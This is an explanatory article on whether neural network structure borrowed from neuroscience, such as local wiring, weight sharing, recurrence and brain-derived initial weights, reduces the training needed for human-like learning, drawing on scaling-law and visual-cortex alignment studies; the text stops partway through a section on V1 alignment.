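# Can network architectures borrowed from neuroscience reduce the training needed for human-like learning?

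## What is the claim, and how is a training budget measured?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, an arrangement that early AI researchers took from the brain's neurons and synapses. Almost all leading AI systems are neural networks. They learn from examples, as children do, but need far more. A child learns to recognise objects and to talk within a few years, and hears fewer than 100 million words before the age of thirteen. A typical language model trains on more than a trillion words, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2025) draw a similar contrast in vision, where brains learn "without explicit supervision and with little data" and deep networks need huge training sets labelled with the right answers.

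One response to this gap is to copy more of the brain. Its supporters hold that structure borrowed from nervous systems reduces the training a network needs. An animal's genome directs the growth of circuits that already do useful things, so the animal has less to learn from experience. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* compares the dozens of terabytes of text behind GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with the far smaller experience from which a toddler learns to speak or a squirrel learns to get around. The genome is much too small to list every connection in a brain, so it has to pass on compact wiring rules, a constraint known as the genomic bottleneck. The essay suggests that networks grown from similarly compact rules could learn from much less data. Evolution took some 500 million years to find the rules that animals use, and a training budget has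 to count that search somewhere.

The opposing view is that neuroscience becomes unnecessary once a general-purpose network, trained for long enough, behaves as people do. Recent history gives this view some support. Around 2015, brain-inspired recurrent networks looked like the way forward in speech and language, but the field changed direction after the transformer, which bears little resemblance to neural circuits, was introduced in 2017. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recounts this history and predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging. It stops short of the full view, though, because it expects some borrowing to continue. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) also finds that the machinery of recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little", but adds that artificial systems have yet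 to match the brain's efficiency and flexibility. Both observations can be true, because a network could match human behaviour and still need a thousand times as much experience to learn it.

The gap alone does not show that networks lack the right structure. Children also learn differently: they move about, choose what to look at and get answers from the people around them. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents a framework in which the way children learn from information, more than the amount they receive, explains their speed with language. A fair test of the structural claim would therefore hold the data and the learning procedure fixed and change only the architecture. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a competition, holds only the data fixed. Every entrant trains only on the same 863 hours of video, filmed from children's point of view, and the organisers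 ask whether new architectures or new algorithms can close the gap. Since an entrant may change both at once, a winning entry would still not show which change improved its performance.

### How a network learns

Each unit in a network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through (the weight), and adds up the results. It then applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes on the resulting number. Units are usually arranged in layers. In a network that recognises objects, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last layer produces a score for each category, such as "dog" or "chair".

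Training sets the weights. At the start they are usually random, so the answers are worthless. The training program shows the network a photograph with a known label, compares the scores with the correct answer and computes an error. A procedure called backpropagation then works back from the output through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

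new weight = old weight − (step size × change in error per unit change in weight)

The program repeats this millions of times. Self-supervised learning does not need labels because the right answer is already in the raw data, such as the next word of a text or a hidden part of a picture that the network has to predict.

Researchers don't think the brain learns by exact backpropagation. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reviews the objections. One is that backpropagation sends errors backwards through an exact mirror image of the forward connections, which biologists have not found in real tissue. A network can therefore have a brain-like layout and still learn by a method unlike the brain's. Most claims about borrowed structure concern the layout.

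That layout is the architecture: which units connect to which, and how. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. A designer also chooses the initial weights or, more often, the distribution from which the program randomly draws them. The architecture and the initial weights both contribute to the network's inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has seen any data. Every learner has one. A brain-derived prior is an inductive bias that a designer takes from findings about nervous systems, such as local wiring or feedback loops.

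The best-known example is the convolutional network. Each of its units processes a small patch of the image, and the network uses the same weights at every position, so a vertical-edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere else too. Etter traces the idea to the visual cortex, where neurons tuned to particular features form a hierarchy. A vision transformer (ViT) has much less of this structure built in. It cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to compute how strongly each pair is related. It mostly has to learn from data that neighbouring patches tend to belong to the same object.

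Designers can also borrow recurrence from the brain. A recurrent network feeds activity back into itself, so the same units process one input several times. Standard transformers have no such loops and send each input through their layers once.

### What a training budget counts

A training budget is the amount of training a network needs to reach a stated level of ability. The level has to be set first, because a network that stops early at a poor score will seem to need little training by any measure. The size of the budget then depends on the unit used to measure it.

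The simplest way to measure a training budget is to count examples, such as images, sentences or words. A learner that needs few examples is called sample-efficient. Repeating an example usually doesn't add to the count. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on no more than 100 million words, let entrants reuse the same text as often as they liked (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*).

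The number of labelled updates counts every showing of a labelled image, including repeats. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images, so 43 passes through it make about 55 million labelled updates. The name is slightly misleading, because in practice the weights change once per batch of images, not once per image. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used batches of 512 for many of their networks. Some neuroscientists instead multiply the number of showings by the number of weights that training can change, which gives totals in the thousands of trillions.

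The last unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. A learner that needs few of these is compute-efficient. For transformers there is a convenient rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOPs, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of training items the network processes, including repeats. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token (a word or piece of a word), the network performs one multiplication and one addition per weight. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations, which adds four per weight.

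Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and their text ran to about 23 billion tokens. One pass through it would cost

6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs,

or a little under two and a half days' work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. But their usual schedule ran for 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, some 131 billion tokens in all. On that schedule the model reads the text almost six times and the bill rises to about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with no new examples at all.

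Published values of N are not always comparable. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layers, which turn words and their positions into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study counted every parameter. The same model can therefore have two different values of N and two different compute estimates.

The rule fails for convolutional networks because they reuse their weights across the image, which is also what makes them interesting here. If a filter of nine weights visits 10,000 positions, each weight takes part in 10,000 multiplications per image but counts as only one parameter. Recurrence has a similar effect, since running the same units four times takes about four times the arithmetic and adds no parameters. A vision transformer stays closer to the rule, provided D counts patches and not whole images. Gokce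 and Schrimpf found that C relates to N and D differently even across families of convolutional networks. They replaced the rule with C = m(ND)ⁿ and estimated m and n from their own networks. Anyone who compares a convolutional network with a transformer by parameters and images alone can easily get the compute wrong.

### Four meanings of "human-like"

The word "human-like" covers at least four different measurements, and a network can do well on one of them and badly on the next.

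The most familiar measure is the task score, the share of answers a network gets right. Two networks can both score 80 per cent but make different kinds of errors. One might mistake dogs for wolves, as a person might, while the other mistakes them for sofas. Behavioural alignment captures this difference by measuring how closely the pattern of right and wrong answers matches that of humans or monkeys. Neural alignment measures how well the network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same images. The last measure is the speed and course of learning, which covers how much experience the learner needs and whether its abilities appear in the same order as a child's. Only this last measure bears directly on the training budget. A network that resembles an adult brain after training on 55 million labelled images may have learned in a way no infant could.

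Much of the evidence for brain-derived priors depends on neural alignment. Most of the work concerns the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT) that primates use to recognise objects. Gokce and Schrimpf use a set of tests called Brain-Score. For the V4 and IT tests, experimenters showed monkeys 2,560 images and recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT.

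1. The researchers show the same images to the network and note the activity of the units in one of its layers.
2. On 90 per cent of the images they fit a linear regression, which predicts the response at each recording site as a weighted sum of the activities of the network's units.
3. They use the fitted weights to predict responses to the remaining 10 per cent and correlate these predictions with the real recordings.
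4. They repeat this ten times with different splits and divide the result by the highest score the data allow, since recordings are noisy and no model could predict them perfectly.

These tests use brain data to fit only the regression, not the network. The regression can combine the network's units in whatever proportions best predict the neurons' responses. A high score therefore means that some weighted combination of the layer's units predicts those responses well, which is a weaker finding than a match between single units and single neurons.

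To measure behavioural alignment, the researchers train a simple classifier on the network's late-stage activity, using 2,160 labelled images, and compare its confusions on 240 other images with those of primates. Many published alignment scores are averages over the four brain areas and behaviour, which can hide differences between them. Gokce and Schrimpf scored neural and behavioural alignment separately across more than 600 networks and found that behavioural alignment kept rising with more compute while neural alignment levelled off.

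### How much experience do children and monkeys get?

The figure for children comes from estimates that a child encounters 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million over twelve years, which Warstadt and colleagues round up to 100 million. This overstates a child's input in one way, because it includes overheard speech as well as speech meant for the child, and the amount of child-directed speech can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups. It also understates the input by leaving out the sights, sounds and other people's reactions that accompany the words. These caveats don't easily explain the gap between children and modern language models, which train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many words. Even BERT, a small model by today's standards, trained on more than 3 billion.

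The usual reference for vision is the macaque. Its inferior temporal (IT) cortex needs at most about 10 million seconds of waking visual experience, or 2,800 hours, to reach its adult state. In recordings from macaques 19 to 32 weeks old, IT represents objects much as it does in adults, although it responds somewhat more slowly.

Whether that budget is small depends on whether one counts images or labels. At one image per second, a young macaque sees nearly eight times as many images as ImageNet contains, and its eyes move more often than that. *Neocortical plasticity* (2019) accordingly describes the ventral stream as learning from a much larger dataset than convolutional networks do, which seems to contradict Passi and colleagues' reference to "little data". The clearer difference is in labels, which are very sparse in an animal's experience. An infant macaque would need someone to name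 five or six objects for it every waking second to receive as many labels as a network does in 43 passes through ImageNet.

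## How can built-in structure reduce the training a network needs?

Training is a search among candidate solutions, and each example rules some of them out. Suppose a learner has to find a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from ten on/off features, which can combine in 1,024 ways. If the rule could be anything at all, the learner has to see every combination, because knowing the answers for 1,023 of them doesn't help predict the last. If the learner considers only rules that depend on a single feature, with yes meaning either that the feature is on or that it is off, there are 20 candidates. A well-chosen example rules out about half of those that remain, so five examples can be enough to find the right one.

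Limiting the learner to 20 rules helps only if the right rule is among them. If the true answer is yes only when two particular features are both on, this learner will never find the rule, however many examples it sees. An inductive bias in a neural network works the same way. It removes candidates or makes training less likely to reach them, so the network needs fewer examples to settle on a good one, provided a good one remains. Using a brain-derived prior means assuming that the structure of nervous systems removes mostly bad candidates.

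### Counting the weights in one layer

The first layer of a typical image-recognition network shows how much training built-in structure can remove. The input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The layer turns these into 64 maps, one for each visual feature it detects. Each map is a grid of 112 by 112 units, for a total of 802,816 units.

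If every unit connects to every input number, the layer has 150,528 × 802,816 weights, or about 121 billion. If each unit instead connects only to a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, copying the local wiring of the visual cortex, it has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, and the layer has about 118 million. In a convolutional network, all the units in a map also share the same 147 weights, so the layer's 64 maps have only 147 × 64 = 9,408 weights.

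| Wiring of the layer | Weights to learn | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit to every input | 121 billion | 121 billion |
| Local patches, separate weights | 118 million | 118 million |
| Local patches, shared weights (convolution) | 9,408 | 118 million |

Local wiring reduces both the number of weights and the arithmetic per image by a factor of 1,024. Weight sharing reduces the number of weights by a further factor of 12,544 but doesn't change the arithmetic per image. It can therefore save training compute only by reducing the number of images the network needs to process.

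A count of weights is not a count of examples, and a network with a thousand times fewer weights doesn't necessarily need a thousand times fewer pictures. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, worked out the number of examples for an artificial task. Each "image" consists of k patches of d numbers. One patch, which can be any of them, contains a pattern in either its positive or its negative form, and everything else is noise. The network has to say which form is present. For training methods such as gradient descent, the small-step procedure that most networks use, they proved that:

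- a fully connected network needs at least about k²d examples;
- a locally connected network without sharing needs between about kd and k(k + d);
- a convolutional network needs at most about k + d.

With 100 patches of 100 numbers each, and ignoring constant factors, the fully connected network needs a million examples, the locally wired network needs 10,000 to 20,000, and the network that also shares weights needs 200. The fully connected network has to learn where the patches are and then learn the pattern separately in each one. Local wiring gives the network the locations of the patches, and sharing lets it learn the pattern once instead of 100 times.

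The proof has to specify the training method because a fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one exactly, by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the same few weights at every position. Gradient descent needs far more examples to find that solution in a fully connected network. Sometimes the obstacle is computation as well as data. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) describes a class of problems that convolutional networks learn efficiently by gradient descent, but that fully connected networks of any manageable size struggle to learn.

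Sharing weights improves accuracy on real photographs. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) trained the same network with and without shared weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The network classified 88.3 per cent of new images correctly with shared weights and 80.9 per cent without them. They then showed the network without shared weights each photograph in 16 shifted positions. This meant 16 times as many image showings, and it raised accuracy to 85.0 per cent, closing a little over half of the gap.

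### Is convolution brain-like?

There is good biological evidence for local wiring. In 1962 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to a bar or edge in one small part of the visual field. They proposed that these cells feed others that still respond when the bar or edge shifts slightly.

Weight sharing has less biological support than local connection. Two neurons that respond to different parts of the visual field have their own synapses, and no known mechanism keeps the strengths of those synapses equal. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) finds "no empirical support" for precise sharing between neurons, but treats local connection as realistic and possibly useful. According to xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, Kunihiko Fukushima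 introduced shared weights in 1980 in the Neocognitron, an ancestor of today's convolutional networks, and wrote in the same paper that it was not known whether real synapses organise themselves this way. When Yann LeCun trained such networks with backpropagation in 1989, he used sharing to reduce the number of weights to learn from a small dataset. In the layer counted above, then, the 1,024-fold saving from local connection has a basis in biology, while the further 12,544-fold saving from weight sharing comes from engineering.

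Some researchers reply that the brain could arrive at nearly the same weights by learning. If every part of the visual field receives the same kinds of input, neurons in different places could develop similar detectors even if unconnected, a point that xcorr credits to the neuroscientist Blake Richards. Pogodin and colleagues propose a more active mechanism, in which the network occasionally enters a sleep-like phase. During this phase, sideways connections make groups of neurons fire together, and a local learning rule pulls the neurons' weights towards the group's average. When they inserted the phase after every batch of training images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 87.4 per cent, within a percentage point of true convolution, but inserting it after every 100 batches gave only 82.0 per cent. To save time, they set the weights directly to the average in these runs, after checking separately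 that a simulated circuit would converge on nearly the same values. The experiments show that frequent averaging can nearly match convolution's accuracy, but leave open whether the cortex averages weights at all.

Others object that the brain treats different parts of the visual field differently, and for good reason. Vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze, the ground looks unlike the sky, and hands usually appear in the lower half of the view. xcorr accepts that convolutional networks are a good match for object recognition near the centre of gaze but argues that they are a poor match over larger areas.

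Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, tested whether people's ability to recognise an object depends on where it appears. They flashed pictures of objects for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen and asked 30 people to name the category. People did better where an object usually appears. The correlation between their accuracy at each position and the object's frequency there in ordinary photographs was 0.56. For a convolutional network, which shares the same weights across positions, it was 0.23. For a network with local connections and separate weights, plus a training penalty that kept neighbouring units similar, it was 0.45. Weight sharing reduces the number of examples a network needs partly by preventing it from learning where objects usually appear, which people do learn, so a design can need less training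 but also behave less like a person.

Alignment scores may miss this difference. xcorr points out that most of the recordings behind Brain-Score come from near the centre of gaze, where shared weights are a reasonable approximation. The dispute also extends to general-purpose networks. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch of the image, as Pogodin and colleagues note, so it also contains structure that neurons cannot copy directly.

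### Three ways to change a learning curve

Counting weights or examples for a single target hides how the benefit of a prior changes with more training. For that, researchers use a scaling law, a curve fitted to the errors of networks trained with different budgets:

L = E + A/C^a

Here L is the error and C is the training budget, counted in examples or in FLOPs. E is the error that would remain after unlimited training. The rest, A/C^a, is the error that training can remove. A sets its size, and a sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. Halving the removable error takes 16 times as much training if a is 0.25, and four times as much if a is 0.5.

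A prior can lower A, so that the network needs a fixed fraction of the training it would otherwise have needed, however low the target error. A prior can also raise a, which is more valuable because the saving grows as the target gets harder. But it can also raise E if it rules out the best solutions. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives QR codes as a case where a convolutional network's bias fits poorly. Convolutional networks exploit the tendency of nearby pixels in a photograph to be related, but one square of a QR code doesn't help predict the next.

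Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, produced all three effects in one mathematical model. The learner is an idealised, extremely wide network with one hidden layer, and its filters each cover s neighbouring inputs. The function it has to learn is a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on t neighbouring inputs. As long as the filters are at least as wide as those pieces, the error falls in proportion to

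1/P^β, with β = α/s,

where P is the number of examples and α measures how smooth the target function is.

For a function with nine inputs, pieces no wider than three inputs and a smoothness of α = 1, a filter that covers all nine inputs (full connection) gives β = 1/9, so halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many examples. A filter that covers three inputs raises the exponent β to 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as many. Weight sharing changed only the constant, dividing the number of examples needed by the number of patches, whatever the target error. When the filters were narrower than the pieces of the function, the error stopped falling because the learner could not represent the function.

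If this held for real networks, it would support brain-derived priors, because the biologically realistic half of convolution would also be the more valuable half. But the model describes networks whose internal features hardly change during training, and real networks learn new features. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, adds that under the same simplification, even a deep convolutional network whose layout matches the target exactly can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with input size. The model explains how local wiring can change the exponent, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does so in practice.

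### An invented example

A prior can lower A and raise E at the same time, and then the answer to "does structure save training?" depends on the target. The following numbers are invented to show how. Suppose a structured network and a general one follow these curves, with C in arbitrary units of training:

- structured network: L = 0.20 + 2/C^0.25
- general network: L = 0.10 + 4/C^0.25

The structured network starts with half the general network's removable error but has twice its error floor. Subtracting each floor from a target error of 0.40 and solving for C gives the training each network needs. For the structured network, 2/C^0.25 must equal 0.20, so C^0.25 = 10 and C = 10,000. For the general network, 4/C^0.25 must equal 0.30, so C^0.25 is about 13.3 and C is about 31,600.

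| Target error | Structured network | General network | Cheaper to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Structured, by about 5 times |
| 0.40 | 10,000 | 31,600 | Structured, by about 3 times |
| 0.30 | 160,000 | 160,000 | Neither |
| 0.25 | 2,560,000 | 506,000 | General, by about 5 times |
| 0.20 | Never | 2,560,000 | General |

The curves cross at 160,000 units, where both networks have an error of 0.30. The structured network needs a fifth as much training as the other to reach an error of 0.50, but five times as much to reach 0.25. A comparison at one budget therefore can't show whether a prior saves training in general, and experiments that follow real networks over a range of budgets are stronger evidence. These curves also don't cover a head start, in which the network begins with some of the learning already done.

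### Which of these effects do real architectures have?

Most researchers have expected a change of architecture to alter A but not the exponent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the network, an empirical pattern that theory only partly explains. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that general features of today's language models fix the exponent for compute at about one-sixth. If they are right, better structure within this class of models can reduce the training needed by some factor, perhaps a large one, but that factor will not grow with scale. However, they present this as a hypothesis and fitted only transformer models, so their evidence can't rule out a different exponent for a very different design.

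A larger change of design seems to alter the exponent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, undoing several of the improvements made to transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent. The models were small, with fewer than 30 million parameters, but the result gives some reason to doubt that resemblance to the brain makes learning more efficient, because the LSTM has brain-like feedback loops and had the worse exponent.

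Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found smaller changes to the exponent within the transformer family. One variant, which adds layers partway through training, reached the same error as a standard transformer with 1.30 times less compute at a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 1.55 times less at 10²⁰. They then trained a larger model with eight times the largest budget used to fit the curve, and its error was slightly lower than predicted. This is fair evidence that the exponent differs, although a rise from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute is modest.

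Chen and colleagues also tested a form of recurrence that repeats a whole block of layers. When fresh text was plentiful, reusing the block's weights took a roughly constant 6 to 8 per cent more compute than giving each pass its own weights. They then limited the training text to 100 million tokens, about the scale of a child's exposure to language, and repeated it ten times. Under this limit, the best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest, and adding passes matched the best result from enlarging the network with 2.2 times less compute. They suggest that overfitting, in which a network memorises its training text at the expense of new text, depends on how many weights the network stores, and extra passes add none.

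A fair comparison between architectures requires careful tuning of each one. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified networks with settings chosen for the standard transformer, its improvement in the exponent disappeared. Most training recipes were developed for standard designs, so an experimenter who reuses one may underrate a brain-derived alternative. Tuning the new design more carefully than the standard one would make the new design look better than it is.

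### Does a bias that helps one task help another?

The QR code suggests that a bias is good or bad only relative to a task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested this by searching for transformer variants suited to single tasks and then trying each variant on the others. A transformer contains two main non-linear functions, one inside its ordinary layers and one in its attention operation. The researchers replaced these fixed functions with adjustable curves and proceeded as follows:

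1. They set aside part of the training data for a task, for example a fifth.
2. They trained several networks in parallel from different random starts, eight for the simplest tasks. Each had its own weights, but all used the same curves. The main data adjusted the weights and the reserved data adjusted the curves.
3. They froze the curves, threw the weights away and trained a new network from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

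Only the curves carry over to the new network, so any improvement in its learning comes from the architecture rather than from knowledge stored in weights.

The algorithmic tasks included adding four-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance and copying a sequence. The specialised networks had only a small change to their architecture, but they learned addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times faster than a well-tuned standard transformer. On some tasks they also reached perfect scores on new problems where the standard network did not, and their results varied less between random starts.

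Little of this benefit transferred to other tasks. It carried over between closely related ones, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed, but many of the specialised networks did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they were not designed for. On English text and computer code, the search found only slight improvements, but the resulting designs worked about equally well across the datasets. On a collection of children's stories, the gain in next-token prediction accuracy was usually less than one percentage point, and it shrank as training went on, which is consistent with a lower A.

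Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers are close to a good design for language but poorly suited to arithmetic. Their experiments were tiny by current standards, and they acknowledge that the differences may vanish with more data. They also searched only for new non-linear functions, not wiring, and optimised for one task at a time, so a design that handles both language and arithmetic well may still exist. If a brain-derived prior speeds up learning on one test, that is weak evidence that it will do so on others, since local wiring, for example, could help a network with vision but not with arithmetic.

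The search also takes compute, as much as eight training runs if it runs eight networks in parallel for as long as ordinary training. A design that learns two to three times faster saves between a half and two-thirds of a run each time someone uses it. It would therefore take 12 to 16 uses to make up for the search, and a narrow design may never get that many.

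## How brain-like are networks before training and after a little of it?

A network can also need less training if it starts with useful weights. Animals seem to start this way. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, too soon to have made millions of corrected attempts. The equivalent in vision would be a network that resembles an adult visual system before it is trained on any images.

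In *Wiring Up Vision*, Geiger, Schrimpf and colleagues tried to build a network that matched the adult ventral stream with as little labelled training as possible. They first circulated their results in 2020 and published the study in 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The amount of training they report is therefore the amount used to make the network resemble a brain. How well it recognised objects was a secondary measure.

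The experiments used CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network whose four blocks of layers stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT. A final linear layer uses the IT block's output to choose a category. At the time, no other model had a higher average Brain-Score across the four areas and behaviour. Full training took 55 million labelled updates (43 passes through ImageNet) and about two and a half days on one graphics processor, and brought the average score to 0.42 out of a possible 1. The percentages below are shares of the fully trained network's score, so a network with "half the match" has an average of 0.21.

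### Three ways to train less

The simplest way to reduce training was to stop it early. CORnet-S reached 50 per cent of its final match to the brain after 100,000 labelled updates, 76 per cent after a million and 97 per cent after ten million. For a young macaque, a million updates would mean seeing one labelled image every ten waking seconds, while full training would mean seeing five or six a second.

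The study bases its claim that 2 per cent of the training gives about 80 per cent of the match on these results. We can learn little from them about brain-derived structure, because the architecture stayed the same throughout. Whenever a learning curve flattens, most of the improvement comes early. Gokce and Schrimpf found that neural alignment flattens in this way, and in this study the last 45 million updates added only 3 per cent of the final score.

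The next strategy changed the starting point. Programs usually draw a layer's initial weights from a single bell curve. Geiger and colleagues built more detailed distributions, as follows:

1. They trained CORnet-S in full.
2. In each convolutional layer after the first, they sorted the trained filters into clusters of similar ones and recorded the centre of each cluster, its spread and how often it occurred.
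3. They fitted each first-layer filter to a Gabor function, a small striped patch that resembles what many V1 cells respond to, and recorded how the angles, stripe widths and other settings varied.
4. They discarded the trained filters and drew new ones at random from the recorded distributions.

"At birth", with no further training, the resulting network had 54 per cent of the trained network's average match to the visual areas and behaviour. The results differed greatly between the visual areas, and between those areas and behaviour.

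| Part of the score | Match at birth, with the new initial weights | Passes through ImageNet to reach about 80 per cent, from ordinary initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Little or no loss | 1 |
| V4 | 75 per cent | 1 |
| IT | 39 per cent | 2 |
| Behaviour | 6 per cent | 7 |

The early visual areas, V1 and V2, are the easy part of this test. They need little training from any starting point, and even the fully trained CORnet-S predicts them less well than the other areas, so a less trained network has a lower score to match. Behaviour, which depends on telling objects apart, ranks last on both measures.

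Geiger and colleagues also reduced the number of weights that training changes. The V2, V4 and IT blocks each contain one down-sampling layer, which condenses the block's activity into its output. Their method, called critical training, trains only these layers and the final classifier and leaves all other weights at their initial values. The network kept more than 75 per cent of the match with only 1.4 million of its 52.8 million weights trained. When the researchers instead froze whole blocks from the bottom up, the match fell below 65 per cent even with more than a quarter of the weights still being trained.

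Finally, they combined all three strategies and counted weight changes, calculated as the number of labelled updates multiplied by the number of weights being trained. Full training makes about 3,000 trillion weight changes. The combined method made 14 trillion, or 0.5 per cent as many, and reached 79 per cent of full training's match to the brain. The abstract of the conference version repeats the results for the separate strategies but omits the combined result, so the separate results are safer to quote.

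The combined method helped most when training was very short. After a single pass through 1,000 images, it scored up to 27 percentage points higher than ordinary training from ordinary initial weights. After the full 43 passes through all 1.28 million images, it scored 17 points lower. The curves cross, as they did in the invented example, because good initial weights help at the start but frozen weights limit how far the network can improve.

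### What did the combination save?

The figure of 14 trillion weight changes is for a network that stops at 79 per cent, while the 3,000 trillion figure is for one that reaches 100 per cent. Ordinary training takes about 100 trillion weight changes to reach 80 per cent, so the saving at nearly the same level is about sevenfold.

Even that saving disappears if training is measured in labelled images. Ordinary training changes all 52.8 million weights at every update, so 100 trillion weight changes correspond to about 1.9 million labelled updates. With critical training, 14 trillion changes correspond to 10 million updates if each changes 1.4 million weights, or about 5 million if each changes 5 per cent of the weights, the share given in the study's abstract. By this arithmetic, the combined method needed roughly three to five times as many labelled images as ordinary training to reach the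 same match.

Critical training doesn't seem to save computing time either. It needs three times as many images, and it cut the time per image by only 30 per cent because the program still has to work the error back through most of the network to reach the early down-sampling layers.

The number of weight changes makes more sense as a measure of biological difficulty. Geiger and colleagues wanted a believable account of how a brain wires itself, and a process that coordinates fewer synapses needs less precise machinery. Their network is an improvement on that measure, but the 200-fold reduction in weight changes is not a 200-fold saving in data or compute.

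Ordinary training reaches 50 per cent of the match after 100,000 labelled updates, so a network that begins at 54 per cent skips only slightly more than that, or six or seven minutes of a run lasting two and a half days. To obtain the distributions, the researchers first had to train a network in full, which took 55 million updates. If each reuse saves about 100,000 updates, it would take about 550 new networks to save as many as the original training used. The researchers also chose the type of distribution using brain recordings, though not those used in the final tests.

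The distributions are still far more compact than a list of weights, which matters if a genome has to carry them, and they can be reused. When Geiger and colleagues applied them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and trained only selected layers, the network kept 91 per cent of its score with almost 80 per cent fewer trained weights. MobileNet, a more compact design, kept 78 per cent of its score. ResNet was an easy test because CORnet-S takes its modules from ResNet. But the ResNet result suggests that the method doesn't depend on a layout with one block for each visual area.

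V2 may need some learning, although the table suggests it needs none. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* compared a convolutional network's responses with recordings from V2 neurons and found a worse fit with random weights than with weights learned from natural images. The two results are compatible if the initial weights in *Wiring Up Vision* are useful because of what they inherited from training.

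### Networks that no training has touched

A cleaner test of architecture uses weights that are not derived from a trained network. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner at Johns Hopkins University published such a test in 2025. They built untrained convolutional networks, fully connected networks and transformers, varied the number of features each network computed, and measured how well it predicted the responses of monkey and human visual cortex to images.

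Convolutional networks with more features predicted brain activity better, provided they also pooled their responses over neighbouring positions. The best of these untrained networks could rival trained ones. Adding features did little for the transformers or the fully connected networks. This contrast suggests that the convolutional networks did not improve only because the regression had more features to combine, since that should have helped the other designs in the same way.

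The experiment found that convolution and pooling produce some of the visual cortex's response patterns without any learning. In the university's announcement, Bonner also suggested that starting from the right blueprint could greatly speed up learning in AI systems. The experiment didn't test that conjecture, because it measured how well untrained networks predict brain activity and never trained them on a task to count the examples they needed.

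Searching for better architectures can make untrained networks even more brain-like. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary procedure, which repeatedly varies network designs and keeps the best, to find convolutional architectures that match brain data. With random weights, the winning networks scored higher on brain alignment than fully trained classification models. Their weights had learned nothing, but finding the designs took a lot of computation and used brain data. Because the search selected for brain alignment, a high score on it is also less surprising than a high score on another measure would be.

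Training can make such differences matter less. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues tested how well nine architectures predicted the responses of human IT to 62 images of objects. All nine did well after the researchers trained them on a task and fitted a weighted combination of their features to the brain data. An architecture that is ahead before training may therefore not stay ahead, at least for this brain area and this small set of images.

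### Does training make a network less like V1?

Several researchers have reported that untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones, which would mean learning a task erases some of the similarity the architecture provides. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, found this in a small convolutional network trained on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The brain data were scans of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects.

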